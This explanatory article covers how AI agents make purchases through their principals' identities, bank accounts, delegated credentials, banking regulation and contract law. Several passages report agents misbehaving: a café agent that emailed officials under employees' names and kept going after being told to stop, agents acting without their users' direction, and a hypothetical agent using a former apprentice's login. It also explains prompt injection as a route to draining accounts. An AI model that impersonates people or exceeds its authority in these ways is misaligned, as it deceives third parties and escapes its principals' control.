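# Why AI agents depend on a human's bank account and legal identity

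## What does an AI agent need a human for when it buys something?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. Buying goods online is a common example. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, because agents also act on outside services such as a flight-booking site. It distinguishes them from traditional software because they can work from instructions that leave out many details. For example, the owner of a small workshop can type that the coolant pump has failed and that a new one should cost about $400, and the agent can look up the part, compare sellers and check out.

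An AI agent can't buy anything for itself, because only a legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Legal persons are either human beings (natural persons) or organisations such as companies (juristic persons). An AI agent is neither, and *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that AI agents should not become legal persons. The legal buyer therefore has to be someone else, normally the agent's principal, which is the person or firm on whose behalf it acts.

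Some American state legislators want to write this position into law. A Missouri bill that came before a Senate committee in March 2026 would declare that AI cannot own property, count as a person or serve as a company's manager or director, and it would make the owner or user responsible for any harm, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). Cody Maynard said he filed a similar bill in Oklahoma so that a business could not escape punishment by blaming its AI, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). Both bills were still proposals at the time, and neither would change who can make a purchase.

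### One pump, five records

To place an order, the agent first needs an account with the seller. It has to give a name, an email address and a delivery address, and a trade supplier may also require a company or tax number. The agent enters the workshop's details and the seller keeps them in its customer file, often without anyone checking them. Chan and colleagues note that some online services can tie an action only to a pseudonymous user, not to a particular legal entity. Public offices don't always check identity either. Willison (2026) quotes an account of an AI agent running a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that hands real businesses to AI agents to see how they fail. The agent applied to the Swedish police for an outdoor seating permit through an online service that did not require BankID, Sweden's electronic identity.

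Placing the order forms a contract between the seller and the workshop, and the seller's order system stores what the workshop bought, at what price and on what terms. The owner's instruction and the log of what the agent did are stored separately. The company that provides the agent may hold them, and the owner may not have saved a copy. In a dispute, they could matter more than the seller's record. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, a law-firm note, gives the hypothetical example of a consumer who asks an agent for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair she would never have chosen. The hard part is proving what she authorised. For the same reason, ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* advises shoppers to keep their instructions, spending limits and approvals along with the receipt.

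The agent then pays with a delegated credential from its owner, which is a card, token, login or signed permission that lets an agent spend from someone else's account. Here it is the workshop's company card. The name on the card account is more reliable than the one in the seller's file, because banks must establish who a customer is before serving them, a duty usually called know your customer, or KYC. The bank keeps the identity file and the statements, while the card network and the seller's payment processor keep records of the transaction. Visa also requires platforms that let users order through AI agents to register with the network, verify the user's instruction and preserve the details of each transaction, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*.

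Andon Labs used the simple version of this arrangement at a shop in San Francisco. SFist (2026) reported that the company signed a three-year lease and told an agent named Luna to create a store there for less than $100,000, using the company's credit card. Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, according to blooloop, but Andon Labs owed the card bill.

Delivery requires a name, a street address and, usually, someone to receive the goods. The carrier records the workshop as the recipient, and perhaps takes a signature from whoever answers the door, who may know nothing about the order. Anyone recorded this way is a named person, meaning the person or firm whose name is on the account, the order or the delivery, whether or not they directed the purchase. Receiving goods can burden people who had no say in ordering them. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business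 Boomed* reports that when the Stockholm café's agent missed its wholesaler's deadlines, it placed emergency orders with a grocery service. One arrived at five in the morning, so a barista had to come in on his day off.

Finally, someone fits the pump. If the workshop's own mechanic does it, the only record may be a line in a maintenance book. An outside fitter would invoice the workshop. An agent can arrange labour without being the employer. Luna hired two full-time workers for the San Francisco shop, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay.

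### A name on file and an accountable person

Every record of the pump order points to the same small firm, which wanted the pump, can pay for it and is easy to find. A case like this makes it easy to confuse two claims. The weak claim is that the paperwork for every purchase names some legal person. This is only generally true, since a seller that never checks names will accept an invented one. The strong claim is that every purchase has an accountable principal, which requires much more than a name. Three tests define what else is required.

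A purchase is traceable if the records lead to a real person. It is attributable if that person directed or allowed it. It is answerable if a court, a bank or some other authority can make that person pay, stop or face punishment. Lawyers who write about these disputes divide them similarly. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* covers, in order, who acted, what the principal authorised, and who bears the loss.

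The strong claim needs all three. If the buyer named on the pump order does not exist, an inquiry will find only a form, with nobody behind it whose intentions or money could matter. If the buyer exists but had nothing to do with the order, penalising them gives whoever sent the agent no reason to behave differently.

Knowing who directed a purchase often isn't enough to hold that person answerable for it, though people tend to assume it is. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want the law to tie every AI action to a human, but they concede in *How to Count AIs* that an identifiable principal may still be out of jurisdiction, dead, hard to locate or "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to be worth suing. An owner can also arrange for the named party to have no money. Claudio Zucca describes how this might happen if AI systems became legal persons, in an abstract that Solum (2026) reproduces in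 *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*. Such entities would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split one business among many of them, each of which could be clearly identified but have very little capital to cover the harm it did.

If an agent misreads its instructions and orders a $4,000 compressor, the owner's bank may well treat the payment as hers, even though she never wanted the compressor. "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility," Aaron Painter told Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*. Painter runs an identity-verification company and so has an interest in the subject, but the banks' own terms partly support him. Wells Fargo and Citi have said that customers who let an agent into their accounts accept responsibility for its mistakes, according to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026). Under terms like these,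 the owner is responsible for the compressor, although she allowed the purchase only in the loose sense that she gave the agent her card. American Express, by contrast, has promised to protect eligible customers from charges that result from an agent's error, CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports.

In a variant of the original order, the agent cannot get into the workshop's account. In an old email, it finds the login of an apprentice who left two years ago but still has a trade account with the seller, with thirty days to pay, and it uses that account to order the pump. The purchase is traceable, because the seller's records lead to a real man at a real address. But he didn't ask for the pump or let anyone order it for him. He has no control over the agent, so he can't stop it from ordering again, and once he shows that the order was not his, the seller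 is unlikely to collect the $400 from him. The weak claim holds for this purchase, but the strong claim fails if the man on the invoice is supposed to be the accountable principal. A patient investigator could still reach the workshop through the delivery address, but the name on the account was supposed to make that unnecessary.

An AI agent has already used people's names in dealing with officials without a human deciding that it should. Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, emailed the alcohol licensing department under an employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a human name faster. After being told to stop, it did the same under a different colleague's name, PYMNTS reports. The damage was probably slight, since these were emails, not purchases, and anyone who asked could have found out that Andon Labs was behind the café.

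Less clear-cut cases may turn out to be more common. Sebastian Heyneman, who founded a technology startup in San Francisco, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to CBS News, it secured one for $30,000, which he could not afford. The agent was clearly his, and he had asked for the slot, but it is debatable whether he had authorized that price. Even if he owed the fee, a creditor would have little leverage over him because he could not pay it.

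### Where the claims stop, and why people argue about them

Both claims concern buying, but an agent that operates equipment somebody has already connected to the internet needs no account, card or delivery address. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives the example of a bulldozer and suggests that only agents with a responsible human behind them should have permission to drive one. Checks on the bulldozer's purchase would not enforce that rule, because the owner may have bought it properly years earlier.

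The claims also don't cover an agent that talks someone into acting for it. If an agent persuades the mechanic to buy a pump with his own money, the purchase passes all three tests because the buyer is willing, solvent and identifiable, even though the idea came from the agent.

People disagree about whether it is good that AI agents depend on a human's bank account and legal identity. Those in favour see the dependence as a safeguard. If an agent can spend only through someone's account, the account holder has a reason to watch it, and anyone it harms can start by seeking redress from the account holder. Chan and colleagues compare the link between an agent and a legal entity to the licence plate that ties a car to its driver. They add that sellers may be more willing to deal with an agent if they know they can get redress. Ball would also have an agent's order show every party whose agent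 placed it.

Bank customers have been giving AI agents their usernames and passwords, against the banks' terms. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* covers the public dispute this caused in October 2026. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said that letting in just any outside agent was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". David Sacks, the White House AI czar, responded to reports of the practice by saying that most of it was customers delegating tasks, that it was not a cyberattack, and that banks should support agents their customers have authorised. But Sacks also suggested that banks could limit agents to reading an account, and he called the power to make transactions "a different risk category", so neither man wants an unvetted agent moving money freely.

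A third group accepts that the dependence is a safeguard but doubts that it works on anyone except the honest. The workshop owner gives her own name because she has no reason not to, but a thief gives someone else's. Chan and colleagues make a related point about agents in general: a lack of oversight and redress could hold back beneficial uses but may not deter people with bad intentions. Arbel and colleagues expect even well-meaning users to prefer that their agents' actions be hard to trace back to them, because any agent might one day cause a liability.

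The same article also gives the best reason to think the dependence still has some force. Arbel and colleagues point out that starting another copy of an AI model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or creating a corporate one. That difference may not last, and how well the dependence works as a safeguard depends largely on how much it costs to borrow, rent, steal or invent a name that a bank and a seller will accept, compared with what the buyer stands to gain from using it.

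## Why can an AI agent not hold a bank account, and how does it pay instead?

*Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a US federal regulation that the government publishes online in the eCFR, requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, plus a date of birth if the customer is a human being. Americans and American companies must give a taxpayer number, while foreigners can give a passport number. A company's address must be a physical location, such as its principal place of business. An AI agent may have a name, but it has no birth date, home or taxpayer number, so it could not truthfully provide these details on its own behalf.

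The bank must then check the details until it can reasonably believe that it knows who the customer is. It can look at a driver's licence or a company's articles of incorporation, compare the details with a credit bureau's records, or both. It may finish these checks within a reasonable time after the account opens and let the customer use the account in the meantime. It must also compare the name with government lists of suspected terrorists and keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

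Customers don't have to appear in person for any of this, and the rule doesn't address who fills in the application, so an agent can do it for them.

### Who counts as the customer

FindLaw's *§ 31.1020.100 Definitions* currently defines a customer as a person that opens a new account, or an individual who opens one for somebody without legal capacity, such as a minor, or for "an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club". "Person" here covers human beings, companies, partnerships, trusts, associations and other bodies that the law recognises as legal personalities, but the list does not include software.

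The clause about minors and clubs would not make an AI agent the bank's customer, even though an agent, like an unincorporated club, is not a legal person. When a father opens a savings account for his eight-year-old daughter, the bank takes his birth date and taxpayer number because he is the customer. Likewise, when the treasurer of an unincorporated chess club opens an account for the club, the treasurer is the customer. If a bank treated an AI agent as an entity of this kind, the customer would be the individual who opened the account for it. If the bank treated the agent as a tool, the customer would be whoever used it to open an account. These conclusions about agents are inferences from the wording of the Treasury Department's 2003 rule, *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions*, whose example of such an entity is a group of people.

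Because of the clause, this rule also does not require the father's bank to collect the daughter's details. By the same logic, it does not require a bank to record that an agent exists when a customer opens an account for the agent to use. The bank's file would identify a real human but contain nothing about how closely that human supervises what the agent buys.

### Owning an account and operating one

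An agent can still operate an account that belongs to someone else. The identification duty applies when someone opens an account, and the definition of "customer" excludes people who already have one, provided the bank reasonably believes it knows who they are. If the workshop's owner gives an agent her password three years after joining the bank, the rule does not require a new check.

The rule requires a bank to look into signatories and other people with control over a company's account only when it considers the case risky and can't verify the company in the usual ways. Banks must also monitor accounts for suspicious transactions for as long as the accounts are open, but an agent's purchase of a pump from the workshop's usual supplier wouldn't look suspicious.

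A company can own an account, so a bank also needs to identify the people behind the company. The eCFR text on anti-money-laundering programmes requires banks to maintain information about the beneficial owners of company customers, meaning the humans who ultimately own or control them. Under a companion rule, 31 CFR 1010.230, the bank must identify as beneficial owners each individual who owns at least 25 per cent of the company, directly or through other companies, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. If five friends own 20 per cent each, none reaches the threshold, but the company still has to name a manager. Some customers are exempt, including companies listed on the main American stock exchanges.

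Only a human can be listed as an owner or manager on the bank's form. Even if an agent made every decision in a business, the company would have to name a person as its manager, though that person might manage very little. The bank must verify that the named individual exists and is who they claim to be, but it can generally accept the company's word that this individual is an owner or manager, unless it has reason to doubt this.

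International standards are similar but give more attention to whoever operates the account. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body whose recommendations most countries write into their own laws. It calls on countries to ban anonymous accounts and make banks identify both customers and beneficial owners. Its definition of a beneficial owner includes the human on whose behalf a transaction takes place, which nearly describes an agent's principal. The FATF also expects banks to identify anyone who claims to act for a customer and to confirm that the customer authorised them.

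The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, makes similar duties directly binding, also with a 25 per cent threshold. An employee who operates a firm's account in Munich would have to identify himself to the bank. This duty would probably not apply to an AI agent doing the same job, because the regulation refers to persons who act for a customer. A bank could argue that the company supplying the agent is the person acting, but the regulation doesn't settle the point.

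In April 2026, Meow, an American financial-technology company, introduced business accounts that an AI agent can open. The agent fills in the application in place of an employee, but the business owns the account. American rules still require the bank that holds the deposits to verify the business and identify its large owners and one manager.

The person the bank verifies may therefore not be the person who instructs the agent. At the workshop they are the same woman. In a firm of thirty people, the bank's file might contain the founder's passport details, while an office manager with no shares tells the agent what to buy. An investigator who started from the bank's file would find the founder first and would need the firm's internal records to identify the office manager.

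### How an agent gets permission to spend

Agents pay with delegated credentials, which differ in how much they let the agent do and how much they reveal about the agent. The four main kinds in late 2026 were shared logins, capped virtual cards, agent tokens from the card networks, and signed mandates.

A shared login is the simplest and crudest way to give an agent access to an account. The customer gives the agent her username and password, and the bank's systems can't distinguish the agent from her. The agent has all of her permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Sharing a login also defeats multi-factor authentication, which is supposed to confirm that the customer herself is there by requiring a second proof, such as a code sent to a phone.

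Banks already have a better arrangement for human helpers than sharing the owner's login. Under Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a customer can appoint a delegate, who enrols with his own username and password. The customer can restrict a guest user to viewing the account or let a representative make specified transactions. The bank therefore records a bookkeeper's actions under his own login, but it records an AI agent's actions under the owner's login if the agent borrows it.

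A virtual card is a card number that an issuer generates for a limited purpose and links to a real account. The workshop's owner could create one that works once, for no more than $400, and give only that number to the agent. If the agent misunderstood and tried to order the $4,000 compressor, the issuer would decline the payment. Robinhood, an American investment platform, applies the same idea to whole accounts. It keeps an agent's funds separate from the customer's other money, sets limits and provides a kill switch, but it leaves the risk with the customer, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

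Visa and Mastercard already use tokenisation for phone payments and have adapted it for AI agents. The network replaces the card number with a substitute, called a token, that works only in a particular setting, such as on one phone. An agent's token works only when that agent is acting for one particular cardholder. The seller does not receive the real card number, and a thief who copied the token would find it hard to use elsewhere. The issuer can also recognise that an agent made the payment, and can cancel the token without cancelling the card.

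None of these credentials gives the bank the customer's instructions. At the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, panellists discussed how banks might verify what a shopper had delegated. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Signed mandates are an attempt to record that authorisation.

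### Google's protocol, step by step

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. Its open technical rules let agents, sellers and payment firms exchange mandates, which are digitally signed records of what somebody approved. The signature lets software detect any later change to the record. The protocol can handle cards, bank transfers and stablecoins.

Suppose that the workshop's owner is at her computer when she asks for the pump. In the original version of AP2, the purchase then goes through these steps:

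1. The agent searches for pumps and asks a seller for an offer.
2. The seller assembles a basket with the exact pump, price and delivery terms, and signs it. The signature commits the seller to those terms.
3. A credentials provider, which is a service such as a digital wallet that holds the owner's payment methods, supplies a way to pay.
4. The owner sees the final basket on a trusted screen that the agent doesn't control. She approves it with a cryptographic key stored on her device. This produces a cart mandate.
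5. The card network and the issuer receive a payment mandate, a shorter record which indicates that an agent took part and whether the human was present.
6. The issuer approves the payment, declines it or requires further proof from the owner.

If the owner expects to be away, she can sign an intent mandate beforehand. It might allow one coolant pump of a certain type, for no more than $400, until Friday. The agent can then buy without her within those limits. A seller who doubts that an offer fits the mandate can require her to come back and confirm.

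Each party receives different information about her. The agent has her request and the order details but, by design, doesn't handle her full card number. The seller gets evidence that she approved the purchase and the details it needs to ship the pump, but doesn't see her bank's identity file. The credentials provider knows which payment accounts she uses. The card issuer, which verified her identity when she opened her account, now also knows that an agent was involved, but would normally need to see the signed basket only in a dispute.

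This would help in a case like that of the shopper who asked for the best deal on running shoes. If she had signed for the exact pair, the dispute would be short. With an intent mandate that mentions only "the best deal", the parties would agree on the wording but still argue about what she meant.

A mandate shows that someone unlocked the owner's device and approved the basket, but not who did. AP2 relies on the issuer's earlier identity check to connect the device to a legal person, and on the device's lock to keep other people out. If an apprentice knows the owner's PIN, a mandate he approves will look the same as one the owner approves.

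### How US banks responded in October 2026

The banks' main quarrel was with shared logins. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. Users could connect their financial accounts to it through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks, as Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, reported. On October 13 Jamie Dimon announced that JPMorgan Chase would not let outside agents act in customers' accounts, and other large institutions published their own positions within about a week. The National Law Review compares four of them:

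| Institution | Position on outside agents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents that log in with a customer's credentials | Reading account data through providers such as Plaid |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse | Is developing connections that provide information but can't move money |
| Citi | Bars agents from logging in or making transactions | Limited reading through certain providers |
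| Wells Fargo | No outright ban, but new terms from November 24 put the risk on the customer | Use of agents, unless the bank restricts a particular tool |

Bank of America also limited agents' access to consumer deposits. The bank intended to keep the limits until it had worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and it thought a human should approve money leaving an account (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*).

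An Axios report drew wide attention to the practice on October 22, nine days after Dimon's announcement. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, wrote that major banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customer accounts, and that the customers had usually let them in. Her unnamed sources also described agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

There is fairly little evidence for that last claim. Mills gave CBS News the example of an agent that called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder, but she said the agents were not draining accounts. Morgan Stanley told Axios it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, although sources said it had begun blocking third-party agents. Schwab's chief executive put the attempts by agents to move client money at just 10 to 20 a week, according to the National Law Review,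 though a firm can count only the attempts it recognises.

Several of Mills's sources described a problem that matters more for accountability. Many banks can't tell whether a customer directed what an agent did in an account. One executive said it was hard to distinguish one agent from another, or an agent with the user's permission from one that had gained access without it. In such cases the bank knows whose account it is, so the payment is traceable, but it can't tell from its own records whether the payment is attributable to the account holder.

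Banks had strong security reasons for keeping agents out of accounts. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, warned that a fraudster could use prompt injection to empty an account, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The institute argued that the models' training against such attacks was far from good enough.

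But banks also had money at stake. Checking accounts pay about 0.1 per cent on average, while alternatives pay between 3.3 and 5 per cent, and an agent could automatically move a household's idle cash to whichever pays more. The National Law Review cites one estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan has meanwhile started a pilot of Smart Cash, its own tool that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to earn more, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts*. The pilot shows that JPMorgan doesn't object to all software that moves customers' money, but it doesn't refute the security argument, because the bank can vet its own tool more easily than Meta's.

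These restrictions don't stop an agent from shopping with a card, because paying a seller by card doesn't require the agent to log in to a bank. The workshop's agent could still buy its pump with a virtual card from a bank that blocks Muse. Sellers can be the bigger obstacle. Amazon bars unauthorised agents from shopping or browsing on its site, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Target accepts agents' purchases and treats them as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

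### Who bears the loss when an agent overspends

Federal Regulation E protects American consumers against unauthorised debit card payments and electronic transfers from bank accounts, and Regulation Z protects them against unauthorised credit card payments. Both give strong protection against thieves but much less against a helper the customer chose.

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. If someone finds a lost debit card and buys a television with it, the cardholder is liable for at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the loss. If she takes longer, she may be liable for up to $500. If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she can also lose any money the thief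 takes afterwards that she could have protected by reporting in time.

The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an access device, such as a card, a code, or a username and password, until she tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. Under the regulation's official commentary, the consumer is fully liable if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, goes beyond what she allowed.

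If the same reasoning applies to agents, a consumer who lends her debit card to an agent for a $400 purchase has to bear the loss when it spends $4,000, because she gave the limit only to the agent and not to the bank. A virtual card with a $400 limit would have stopped the payment. A signed mandate would give her good evidence against the seller or the agent's provider, but it would not automatically entitle her to a refund from the bank.

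Regulation Z caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but a payment counts as authorised if the user had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority can arise when the cardholder's conduct makes it reasonable for others to believe that the user had permission. If she gave an agent her card number and it has bought things for her before, it would probably have apparent authority. She can still dispute a credit card charge for goods that never arrived or that differ from what the seller agreed to deliver, and she can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. This doesn't help if the seller delivers the compressor that the agent ordered.

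A business has less protection, because Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. For the workshop's bank account, the contract with the bank and state commercial law determine who bears a loss. The $50 cap for credit cards also applies to business cards, but an organisation with at least ten employee cards from one issuer can agree to different terms.

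Banks have used their contracts to settle whether an agent's transactions count as authorised. Wells Fargo's agreement of May 2026 already treated everything a human delegate did as authorised by the customer, including transactions "you did not want or intend". According to the National Law Review, the terms that took effect in November treat every transaction an agent initiates as authorised and disclaim any duty to monitor agents. The bank's own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, is milder, and warns that the bank may treat requests through an AI tool as if they came directly from the customer.

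Chase has adopted a similar clause, even though it blocks outside agents. From January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does, which matters if an agent gets past the block. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, reports that the banks' warnings also cover hacked agents.

Such terms attribute a payment to the customer by contract, whether or not the customer directed it. They also remove much of the bank's financial incentive to catch an agent's mistakes, and the customer may not be able to catch them in time either.

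Private cover fills some of the gap. Muse includes free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for purchases that go wrong through damage, loss, price drops and other problems, according to Cybernews. That would pay for the pump, but it would pay at most $1,000 towards a mistaken $4,000 order, and only if the cover extended to an agent's own errors.

### Where the law is unsettled

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, voids agreements that waive the protections it gives consumers. In a lawsuit over a disputed transfer, it also requires the bank to prove that the transfer was authorised. Banks can enforce their new terms against a customer whose agent overspent, because the commentary on family members and co-workers already supports holding the customer liable. Their position is weaker when it was doubtful from the start that the customer had authorised the agent.

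Both regulations define an unauthorised payment as the act of a *person* other than the customer, and an AI agent is not a person. A bank could argue that the agent is a tool, so the customer made the payment herself, or that the company behind the agent is the person to whom she gave access. Either argument leaves her with the loss. The customer could reply that she did not initiate a payment she neither requested nor knew about, and that nobody else had her authority to make it. She would still need to identify another person who initiated it, and if the software malfunctioned, there may be no such person.

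Prompt injection is a harder case. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in a product page, and the workshop owner's personal agent sends him $2,000 from her checking account. The transfer looks unauthorised because the fraudster is a person, he had no authority, and she gained nothing. But a bank could answer that she gave the agent her login and the agent made the transfer. Regulation E's commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief obtains an access device through fraud. It does not address a thief who deceives software that already has the access device.

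Under the ordinary rule, a customer stops being liable for a helper's transfers once she tells the bank she has withdrawn permission. But if an AI agent uses the customer's login, the bank may be unable to block it without locking her out too. The National Law Review advises banks to record the agent's name and provider when a customer revokes its access, and to be ready to replace her credentials and reset her registered devices.

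Officials have not resolved these questions. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for assistant secretary of the Treasury, who should be responsible if a rogue agent made an unauthorised transfer. She called the question "incredibly timely" but did not answer it, FedScoop reports. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had told a House committee in September that AI developers should be liable for what they build. That is hard to reconcile with leaving the whole loss to customers. Lawyers expect the issue to reach the courts (Hill, 2026, *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*).

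Whether banks can keep AI agents out is a separate dispute. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their account data, and in 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share that data with third parties the consumer had authorised. A federal court blocked enforcement, and the first compliance date, April 1, 2026, passed without effect. In August 2026 the bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House for review. Its open questions include who may act as a consumer's representative and whether banks may charge for access. The act defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for one. In 2010 "agent" normally meant a human or a firm, and it is unclear whether the definition also covers a program.

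## Who is bound by a contract that an AI agent makes?

The word "agent" causes confusion in contract law too, because a lawyer uses it to mean a person who acts for someone else, which excludes software. An AI agent can still bring a contract into being. When the workshop's agent orders a pump, the contract is between the workshop and the seller. The agent is not a party to it, just as a telephone would not be if the owner had ordered by phone. The comparison fails when the agent orders something its owner never asked for, because a telephone doesn't choose the product or the quantity.

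### How a machine's order binds a person

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a note by the law firm Proskauer. Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that starts an action or responds to a message without an individual's review. An AI agent that orders a pump while its owner is asleep fits this definition. The section also defines a transaction as something that happens between two or more persons, and it lists human beings, companies and other legal or commercial entities as persons, but not programs.

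Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. In the drafters' example, a carmaker's computer orders parts from a supplier, whose computer confirms the order and arranges shipment. Neither firm can escape the contract by arguing that no human intended it, because the drafters treated the decision to program and use the machines as the intention. The Massachusetts General Court enacted the same rule in its *Section 14*.

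Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments count what a person's electronic agent does as the person's own act. Under the comments, a purchase order is the buyer's whether she types it, her employee types it with her authority, or her computer issues it when stock reaches a set level. A seller can prove in any manner that the order was hers, including by showing that a security procedure worked. A signed mandate of the kind Google's protocol produces would be good evidence.

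UETA's drafters called an electronic agent a tool with "no independent volition of its own". They also foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. They paid less attention to the possibility that one company would make the program and someone else would use it. A comment to section 9 attributes a machine's record to "the person operating or programing the machine", which could mean either the workshop's owner, who operates the agent, or the AI company that programmed it. Under other comments, whoever uses a tool is responsible for its results, which favours treating the order as the owner's.

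The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, in section 7001(h) of the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, as long as their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act doesn't define when actions meet this condition, so that depends on other law. States that have adopted the standard UETA can apply it in place of E-SIGN's general rules, so the federal provision probably matters most in New York.

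In July 2024 the United Nations' trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Its drafters had in mind buyers who use a system that another company runs. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated order is. If they haven't, the order is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. According to the guide UNCITRAL (2025) published with the text, this should be the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For an ordinary pump order, these all point to the workshop.

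The Model Law gives priority to what the parties agree, so businesses may want standard wording for their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms drafted for the European Law Institute, whose governing bodies had not yet approved them as of May 2026.

### Why a program is not an agent in law

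The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of judge-made law that American courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. A program isn't a person and can't consent to anything, so the Restatement's commentary classes programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions unexpectedly, the consequences for its user are the same as if any other instrument had malfunctioned.

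Treating an AI agent as only a tool can leave its owner worse off than if she had relied on an unreliable employee. Suppose the owner of a workshop tells an employee to order four pumps and he orders 40. He had no actual authority to order that many, so the order binds the workshop only if its own conduct gave him apparent authority to do so. Otherwise the workshop can normally refuse the order, and the seller can claim its loss from the employee, because someone who contracts on another's behalf implicitly promises that he has the authority to do so. An AI agent can't make that promise or pay damages for breaking it. If it is only a tool, its order is the owner's order, and she needs another way out of the contract.

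Agency law may still be useful for understanding AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) analyzes them using agency law and the economic theory of what goes wrong when people delegate work. He gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, when it must report back, and whether it may pass work to other agents. Courts have dealt with similar questions about human agents for centuries, but Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work on AI agents. An employer can offer a human agent a bonus, watch what he does and sue him if he cheats. These methods may not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at a speed and scale people can't follow.

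Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed changing the law to treat a program as its user's legal agent, in a 2011 book that Kolt considers the most comprehensive treatment of the subject. Limits on the program's authority could then protect the workshop as a human buyer's limits do. But if the program exceeded them, the seller would have no human buyer to sue for the excess and would bear a loss that the workshop was better placed to prevent.

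Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, although some of the bills that deny AI legal personhood would be obstacles. Each of its acts would need a digital certificate to have legal effect. If an A-corp ordered the pumps, it would owe the price, and a sensible seller would want to know how much money it had before shipping them. Arbel and colleagues propose this mainly because agents sometimes pursue their goals by harmful means without telling any human, and because they think penalties on humans won't be enough to prevent this.

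Agents may come to rely heavily on contracts without being able to own anything. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) imagines a startup whose agents buy market data and negotiate patent licences. He notes that it could be hard to hold the founder vicariously liable if these agents act unlawfully. Vicarious liability makes one person responsible for another person's wrongful act, and an AI agent isn't legally a person.

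### What courts have decided

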